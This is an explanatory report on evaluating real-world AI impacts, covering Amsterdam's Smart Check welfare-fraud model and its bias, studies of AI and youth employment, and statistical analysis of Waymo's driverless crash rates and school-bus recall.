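The developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others. They gave more weight to Western applicants who were worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who were not, and less weight to the rest.

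For example, suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western people are labeled "investigation-worthy". Multiplying the 40 by 1.25 and the 60 by 0.83 makes each group count as 50. The developers would also multiply the remaining 60 Western cases by 0.83 and the remaining 40 non-Western cases by 1.25. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model gains less from inputs that act as proxies for nationality.

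Reweighting nearly eliminated the difference in false-positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap also grew. The city had corrected only for nationality, and its spokesperson later said its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

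Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal averages could hide unfairness to smaller groups. Suppose there are equal numbers of migrant men and women, and a model wrongly flags 2% of the men and 8% of the women. The average for migrants is 5%, so if the average for everyone else is also 5%, a test by nationality would show no difference. Testing every combination of traits would leave too few people in each group for a reliable estimate.

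### The live pilot

According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, Amsterdam tried the reweighted model on real applicants between April and August 2023. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags could now lead to investigations.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports could not easily explain the reversal. The applicants may have differed from the people in the training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

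Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, about 22% more. By the square-root rule used above for interval cancers, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 people, so a difference of 18 would be weak evidence of bias. The real counts may have been different, but a pilot of this size could hardly have proved that the model was fair.

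The accounts of the model's performance also conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, while the share that uncovered a problem was nearly the same as under the caseworkers' process. If that share were 40%, for example, 30 extra investigations would uncover 12 more problems but also put 18 more people through a needless investigation. By this account, Smart Check may have found more problems in total, but it was only about as good as caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

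The city's research site presents the result more favourably. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is easier to check because it explains its method and has published its data, while the city's site gives no figures. However, that data came from the city, which could not reproduce all of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot. If so, a comparison with caseworkers would have to rely on their earlier work on other applications.

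The model was trained on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, so a threshold of 0.56 flagged too many ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would probably have fixed this, according to Lighthouse Reports, but it would not necessarily have removed the bias.

### The welfare recipients' council and the officials

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare policy. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

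The council argued that treating a person's age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. It said that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always regarded the existing process as discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on what they saw as recipients' real problems, such as benefits that don't keep up with the cost of living and officials' distrust of them.

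The developers removed age and some other inputs in response, but the project went on. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said the city wanted to check only people who needed checking. Until 2007, it visited every applicant's home. Bodaar thought an investigation that found nothing could mean the city had "wrongly harassed people", and better selection would have made this rarer. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, valued the city's willingness to test the model and stop if it failed. He doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were too afraid of another scandal.

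The officials and the council disagreed about more than the error rate. The officials assumed the city would keep investigating applicants and asked which way of selecting them was least harmful. The council asked whether the city should profile its residents at all to find so few cases, and a better bias score would not have resolved that question.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. De Koning and others had wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city was returning to caseworkers whose decisions had proved biased in its own test. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

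### Impact assessment as a procedure

An impact assessment starts with a description of the system, its purpose and the people it will affect. The assessors then ask what could go wrong for those people, whether the benefits justify the risks, and what safeguards and ways to complain exist. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed version for outside assessors. It assigns responsibilities at each stage to leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities. The assessors interview people in each role, examine data and test results, rate the system against a list of good practices, and write a report with recommendations.

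Amsterdam completed a data protection assessment, a general AI assessment and the Dutch government's Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which a government answer to parliament describes as a way to map risks to human rights (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The city also consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

The Participation Council gave the people most likely to face an investigation an early say in the project, but it could only advise, not stop it. The elected city council had more power but first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide. Groot Wassink decided to stop the project, and the city council endorsed the decision the following April.

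### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

European law will make a similar procedure compulsory. The European Union's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Before they use a high-risk system, they have to describe

- how, for how long and how often they will use it
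- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do to them
- how staff will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

They must then notify the national market surveillance authority. AI for infrastructure such as roads and electricity is exempt. Smart Check would probably count as high-risk, because the law's list includes systems that authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for benefits.

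The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the law in July 2026 and postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. One reason, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), was that the technical standards for such systems were late. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, a statement from a civil-society group, objects that the change delays protection against harmful AI and that companies are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline.

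Amsterdam had voluntarily done most of what Article 27 requires. It had also consulted the people affected, which the article does not require. An agency does not need the authority's approval to proceed, so it could complete the assessment, record a serious risk and still use the system, unless another law forbids it.

### Do assessments change decisions?

There is little evidence on whether evaluating AI systems leads to better decisions. Kim and colleagues found that most approaches to evaluation come with no empirical test of whether they work, and that audits rarely lead to anyone being held accountable. They tried their own procedure on two systems, one of which allocated housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The procedure identified problems specific to each system, which is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether it improves organisations' decisions.

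In Amsterdam, consultation changed the model's inputs, and the approvals may have encouraged the city to proceed. The city decided to stop after the pilot's bias results came in and de Zwart recommended ending the project. The bias tests probably mattered, because without them the city might not have noticed the problem. But the recent childcare scandal made Amsterdam unusually likely to act on a bad result, and other agencies might not do the same.

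Consultation may also fail to persuade people. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in the design of such systems. If they object to the system's purpose, as they did in Amsterdam, involving them can change the outcome only if abandoning the project is still an option.

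Article 27 will produce more evidence, but comparisons will be difficult because its assessment duty begins on the same day throughout the EU. Researchers could ask agencies to record their plans before each assessment, then count how often the agencies changed or abandoned those plans. They would also need similar agencies without the duty for comparison, since officials drop some projects because of cost or politics, with or without an assessment.

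## AI and the jobs of young workers

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and people around the world soon began using it. Researchers could not run a randomised trial that gave generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to some economies and withheld it from others. Instead, they estimate its effect on employment by comparing workers whose jobs it could change a great deal with workers whose jobs it could hardly change. None of the main studies has found mass job losses, but researchers disagree about whether AI has made it harder for people in their early twenties to get hired.

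### Payroll records and exposure scores

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. National surveys are too small to give reliable figures for narrow groups, such as 22- to 25-year-olds in a particular occupation.

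The records do not show who uses AI, so the researchers relied on exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. Their main scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), in which Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the tasks that make up each occupation. A task counts as 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, as 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and as 0 otherwise. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. A model alone could speed up three of them, and extra software would be necessary for another four:

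exposure = (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5

This score is a prediction about tasks and doesn't measure AI use, so a bank clerk has a high score even at a bank that has never bought an AI system. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a score based on what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, and with five other scores. The results were similar.

### The 19% gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three:

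gap = 0.89 / 1.10 − 1 ≈ −19%

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. This does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by 1.9%, while employment at all ages in the sample rose by about 6%. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

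The gap came from firms hiring fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI after 2022. Young workers already in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and base pay hardly changed.

The researchers also distinguished occupations in which people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly use it for help with their own work. Each standard deviation of additional automation went with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for 22- to 25-year-olds, but slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Among the younger group, help with people's own work had no clear relationship to employment. One possible reason for the age difference is that language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn from experience.

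### Difference-in-differences

The comparison is a simple form of difference-in-differences, the method that Chen and Stratton used to study firms that adopted AI. Suppose a city has 1,000 young people in exposed jobs and 1,000 in less exposed jobs. A few years later it has 890 and 1,100:

difference-in-differences = (890 − 1,000) − (1,100 − 1,000) = −210

As with the firms, this is the effect of AI only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without it. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, high interest rates had held exposed jobs to 1,020 even without AI. The effect of AI would then be 890 − 1,020 = −130 jobs, and the method would have exaggerated it by 80. Researchers can't observe how many exposed jobs there would have been without AI, so they can only look for signs that the assumption is wrong.

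One way to check whether AI reduced young workers' employment is to look at experienced workers, who should feel other shocks but not this effect. If the industries exposed to AI had just had a few bad years, experienced workers' employment should have fallen too, and it did not. But this check does not rule out other causes of a hiring freeze, since any freeze keeps young people from getting jobs while experienced workers keep theirs.

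The comparison group also has to be free of AI's effects. Suppose AI causes 50 young people in the city to become care workers instead of bookkeepers, and nothing else changes. The city now has 950 young people in exposed jobs and 1,050 in the others, a gap of almost 10%, although AI has put nobody out of work. So the 19% figure can't be converted into a number of jobs AI has destroyed.

### France and Canada

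In France, permanent hiring of young people has also fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations (Journal du Net, *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, 2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

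Total employment at firms that use AI intensively was not significantly different from that at other firms. This is compatible with the fall in hiring, because fewer contracts were ending too. If a firm with 1,000 employees goes from hiring and losing 100 people a year to hiring and losing 80, it stays the same size but has 20 fewer openings a year for people looking for their first job. An evaluation that counted only employees would not show this fall in hiring.

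Young people may be finding it harder to get a job, but AI is not necessarily the cause, according to a Statistics Canada study from November 2026 (CityNews Toronto, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). If hiring falls by 20% in jobs with high and low exposure alike, the difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect is zero, even though fewer young people are being hired.

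In the American data, hiring also slowed in both exposed and less exposed jobs, but it fell further in the exposed ones. The national results may therefore differ mainly in the size of that additional fall. France's finance ministry concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

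### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms were recovering from a pandemic hiring boom. Iscenko and Millet (2026) suggest interest rates as an alternative to the AI explanation, which they call "flawed".

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows how much lower employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

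| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates seem to explain little, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and may fit office jobs poorly. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also made little difference, so over-hiring by technology companies cannot be the whole explanation.

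Education matters much more. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, and the pandemic disrupted the studies of people now in their early twenties. If employers are hiring fewer graduates because the graduates have weaker skills, the adjusted figure of −9.1 is closer to the truth. But if AI replaces graduates because it is good at what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Employment also fell in exposed occupations that few graduates enter, which suggests that education is not the only cause.

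The effects of remote work are hard to separate from those of AI because the same jobs tend to suit both. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) also draws this connection from the French figures. Managers may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this finding with payroll data.

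The AI explanation has the most difficulty accounting for a decline that began before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones. It peaked in mid-2020 and lost the whole gain over the 29 months or so before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It fell about 17 points further in the next 43 months, so the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level, but the decline continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against over-hiring as the sole cause, but a weaker one against remote work or poorer schooling, which could also have lasting effects.

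The size of the gap is uncertain too. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, showed a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024 (interval −5.5 to +1.1), while the comparable figure in the ADP sample was 13.2. The two sources agreed for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, but differed sharply for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the survey weights its respondents may explain part of the difference. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms, and some young people may have found work at small or new firms outside it.

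Together, these results make it likely that AI has reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs, but they don't support applying the 19% figure to the whole American economy.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Occupations differ in too many ways for further adjustments to settle the matter. Comparing firms would be more informative, because each explanation predicts that a different kind of firm cut its hiring.

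| Explanation | Where hiring of young people should have fallen most | Data needed besides payroll records |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Firms that adopted AI early | Dates and amounts of firms' AI purchases |
| Interest rates | Firms that depend on borrowing, with or without AI | Firms' debts |
| Over-hiring | Firms that grew unusually fast in 2020 and 2021 | Firms' earlier hiring |
| Remote work | Firms whose staff rarely meet in person | Office attendance |
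| Weaker education | Firms that recruit from the worst-affected year groups | Test scores by year of birth |

Researchers can't yet do this with the ADP data, because ADP removes the firms' identities. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. The decline was sharpest in the states where people use Claude most, as we would expect if AI were the cause, but those states may differ in many other ways.

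Even data on AI purchases would leave some doubt about AI's effect on jobs. Firms that buy AI may already be growing or cutting costs, and a firm may stop hiring beginners before it buys any AI because it expects AI to do their work. Ideally, Brynjolfsson and colleagues would have frequent records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. These would show whether young people had moved to firms outside the ADP sample.

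### Which system, and how soon?

Employment studies can't attribute an effect to a particular AI system. An exposure score describes what language models in general could do, and an accountant may use three different chatbots in a week. If the hiring of young accountants falls, the data don't show which developer should change its product, or whether a different design would have kept more beginners in work.

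Studies of AI's effect on jobs also come late. By the time Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first results in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, its original model was long out of date. An impact assessment, such as those Amsterdam carried out for its fraud model, can be done before deployment, but it has to rely on predicted effects.

Benchmarks cover only an AI system's immediate outputs. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) proposes a new way to evaluate AI that would fill this gap. It calls immediate outputs first-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using a system second-order effects, and broader changes that result from AI's role in society third-order effects. For a program that drafts legal documents, the accuracy of a draft is a first-order effect. If a trainee lawyer stops learning to write drafts, that is a second-order effect,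 and if the profession trains fewer lawyers, that is a third-order effect.

The main tool of Schwartz and colleagues is field testing, where hundreds or thousands of people use an AI system in realistic situations over days or weeks. Researchers randomly assign the conditions where they can, record what people do with the answers, and follow the usual rules for protecting human subjects. Because the researchers choose the system, they know which one caused any difference, and they can test it before release. Schwartz and colleagues concede that field tests are slow and expensive compared with benchmarks, and that even a test with thousands of participants doesn't automatically show effects on the workforce.

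### ARIA

The US government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tried a version of this approach in an evaluation called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). According to *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026), ARIA combined ordinary model testing, field testing and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Using all three can show whether a weakness that experts provoke also appears in ordinary use.

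By May 2026, two NIST researchers and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had developed a standard way to write the situations used to test AI systems, because tests of different systems are hard to compare if each uses different situations. Experts from financial services described six uses of AI, such as preparing reports on suspicious transactions. A language model expanded these into 107 detailed scenarios, and people reviewed each stage. The scenarios are intended for future evaluations and contain no measurements of AI's effects.

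### FRAME

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, intends to make field testing a permanent service. In the March white paper *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) compare today's benchmarks to clinical trials and propose adding something closer to epidemiology, which tracks what happens once a treatment is in general use.

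FRAME plans to run two kinds of trial on the same tasks. In one, large panels of people will use commercial AI systems from home however they like, then report what they did. FRAME will log whether they followed the AI's advice, overrode it, or gave up and went back to their old method. In the other, automated scripts will give the tasks directly to the AI. Comparing the results would show employers how much of the system's apparent ability their staff might fail to use, as the Oxford trial did for medical chatbots.

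A "metrics hub" will turn the records into six groups of measures:

- who uses a system, and how often
- how it changes their work, including time spent correcting it
- whether it works equally well for different groups
- early signs of harm
- its value to organisations
- its longer-term effects on culture and society

Schwartz and Waters do not yet define these measures precisely. They expect to refine the formulas as trials proceed, which is sensible for a new field. But until FRAME has fixed definitions, nobody can check whether two trials measured the same thing.

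So far, FRAME seems to have produced plans and methods but no trial results. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) explains how an organisation can turn its concerns into things evaluators can observe. Its example is a railway company that wants AI to rank job applicants. Managers might ask whether the tool saves time or creates more work, and whether staff come to rely on it too much. The ranking could influence recruiters just by determining which applications they read first, and a test of the scores' accuracy would not detect this. The example is an illustration, and the paper reports no data from a real deployment.

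FRAME's funding could also affect what it studies, because organisations can pay for trials of the systems they use and suggest questions, while young people who never get an interview are unlikely to sponsor a trial. The organisations have no say over methods or publication.

Even a well-run field trial would not be enough to forecast employment. Suppose a trial finds that AI cuts the time junior bookkeepers spend on each client by 20%. A firm that used to need 100 hours of their work a week now needs 80. If lower prices bring in more clients, however, the requirement rises again:

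with 10% more clients = 100 × 0.8 × 1.10 = 88 hours

with 40% more clients = 100 × 0.8 × 1.40 = 112 hours

The same tool can therefore reduce or increase demand for bookkeepers, depending on customers whom the trial did not study. Payroll records show the combined result, but only years later and without identifying the tool. Researchers could link trial results to payroll records if firms disclosed which systems they had adopted and when. FRAME's design makes this difficult because, to protect privacy, it imitates workplaces in its own test environment instead of using organisations' internal data.

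## Crash rates of driverless cars

Investigators can usually trace a crash to a particular car and the company that runs it, but the worst crashes are hard to study because they are rare. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every death on their roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It publishes both its crashes and its mileage, so its record can be used to examine how much can be concluded about rare, severe failures.

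### Perception errors and crashes

A driverless car's perception system identifies the vehicles, people and signals around it. Suppose the system analyses ten images a second and gets everything right in 99.9% of them. At 20 miles per hour, it would make an error about every half a mile. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash with a serious injury about once in 4.8 million miles. A driverless car with the same rate of these crashes would make more than 8 million perception errors for each one.

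Nearly all of these errors are harmless because they last for a single image or concern something irrelevant. The dangerous ones persist at a bad moment. Raising accuracy to 99.99% would remove nine-tenths of the errors but might leave all the dangerous ones. A car can also recognise everything correctly and still do the wrong thing, as Waymo's cars did in 2025 when they stopped for school buses and then drove past them.

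### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so evaluators can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

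p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. A system that passes 300 tests without a failure might still fail 1% of the time.

In 2016 the research organisation RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. It used the human death rate for 2013, when 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial gives

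n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same mileage figure from RAND. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a death. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

A clean record of this length would show only that the cars were no worse than people. Showing that they are better takes much longer if the improvement is modest. If cars have a death rate of A and people a rate of H, the distance at which the difference becomes statistically significant is approximately

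n = A × (1.645 / (H − A))²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations needed for 95% confidence that the cars are better. For cars that are 20% safer than people, with rates in deaths per 100 million miles,

n = 0.872 × (1.645 / 0.218)² ≈ 50

or 5 billion miles, the figure that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes to RAND. Even then, the test would have only about an even chance of succeeding, because the observed death rate could easily be a little above the true one. An 80% chance would take about 11 billion miles.

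*Automated Driving System Safety* criticises such calculations because they rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. For cars that are 80% safer than people, the formula gives 78 million miles. Human drivers would cause fewer than one death on average over that distance, so a fleet that caused none would provide very little evidence that it was safer.

### Waymo's record

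By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of fault.

| Crashes that involved | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
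|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% | −99% to −85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% | −85% to −77% |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% | −85% to −79% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the counts are about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. The intervals account for chance variation but not for errors in the human benchmark.

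Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence than they look. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it had no serious crashes in Atlanta up to March, whereas a typical driver would have had about 1.2. Drivers who crash at that average rate would have no serious crashes 30% of the time (e⁻¹·² ≈ 0.30).

Waymo's method comes from its peer-reviewed studies. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers the first 56.7 million miles and reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected for human drivers, with an interval of 87% to 99%. The newer data show the same reduction, with 15 such crashes compared with an expected 404. The reduction in rear-end collisions is much smaller, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these now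 make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police (interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer injury crashes. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

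These results apply only to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count at Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, but they could not calculate a crash rate because they lacked its mileage. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage voluntarily, so Waymo, which does, may be unusually safe.

### The human benchmark

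Waymo has had to report even very minor contacts to the federal government, while people often don't report crashes to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside as it turns into a parking lot. Until a rule change in 2025, that counted as a crash if the car was driverless. A simple comparison of the two sets of reports would make driverless cars look much more dangerous than they are.

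There are two main ways to correct for this. Waymo estimates the missing human crashes. About 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, so 100 recorded crashes represent about

100 / (1 − 0.32) = 147 real ones

Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply the correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those figures probably understate its advantage slightly.

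Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the driverless data. They read the reports on 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised cars from several companies, and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. These judgments are subjective, but the researchers didn't have to guess how many crashes people don't report. The work took so long that they consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow.

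The choice of roads matters even more. Both comparisons exclude motorways, where Waymo has driven little. Streets also differ greatly between cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix. If a company moved half its fleet from San Francisco to Phoenix, its crash rate would probably fall even if the cars drove no better.

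When Waymo calculates the human crash rate for a city, it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs. For San Francisco, they estimated 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. The difference in areas probably explains much of the rest, although the periods differ too. Waymo's method is better for judging its cars on the streets they use, but it makes the result depend on a statistical adjustment. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 76% lower in Phoenix. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

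A fair benchmark also has to count vehicles in the same way for human drivers and driverless cars. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but comparing it with the figure of one crash in 200 miles would make it seem twice as dangerous.

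Neither comparison adjusts for darkness, because the traffic data don't show how many miles people drive at night. Many driverless cars also travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Empty cars can't explain the whole advantage, because an airbag opens whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction relative to human drivers was as large for crashes in which an airbag opened as for crashes with injuries.

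Insurance claims offer a benchmark that doesn't depend on what people tell the police. According to Waymo, a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only people driving recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference. However, insurers don't usually make claims data public, and people may settle small damage without a claim.

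All these benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers. They are suitable for estimating what happens when driverless cars replace typical driving, but a car that beats this average could still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo uses simulations to compare its software with an alert driver, because nobody knows how many miles alert drivers travel, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

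### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. In their data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about twice RAND's figure, partly because each car in a fatal crash is counted separately. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

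At the same rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo had been involved in none or one, that would be good evidence of a lower rate, but two would not be enough. Waymo's comparison does not list deaths separately but includes them in its count of about three serious crashes. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes.

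The mileage is therefore still too low to support a firm claim about deaths. A lower death rate is likely, since serious injuries have fallen so much and a driverless car has no driver who could be drunk or fall asleep. But this inference assumes that whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths, which could be false if the cars have a fault that appears only in rare situations.

One event can still change the conclusion. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after another car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's June comparison covered five cities, and Dallas was not one of them. If it had been, the crash would probably have counted against Waymo, because the comparison ignores fault.

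### Passing school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop sign. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive on too early. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October. The cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA concluded from this mileage and its discussions with Waymo that similar incidents had probably happened before.

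In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software had long included a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, it could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move. Waymo corrected the software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

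Because none of these incidents involved a crash, they didn't affect the crash rates. The citations would also look rare if Waymo divided them by millions of miles. A more useful denominator would be the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, which isn't in the recall report. If a car met 100 such buses and passed five, its failure rate would be 5%, no matter how many miles it drove.

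The problem continued after the correction. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. An outside audit had found that Waymo's remote assistance followed the industry's best practices, but this could not guarantee that every answer would be right.

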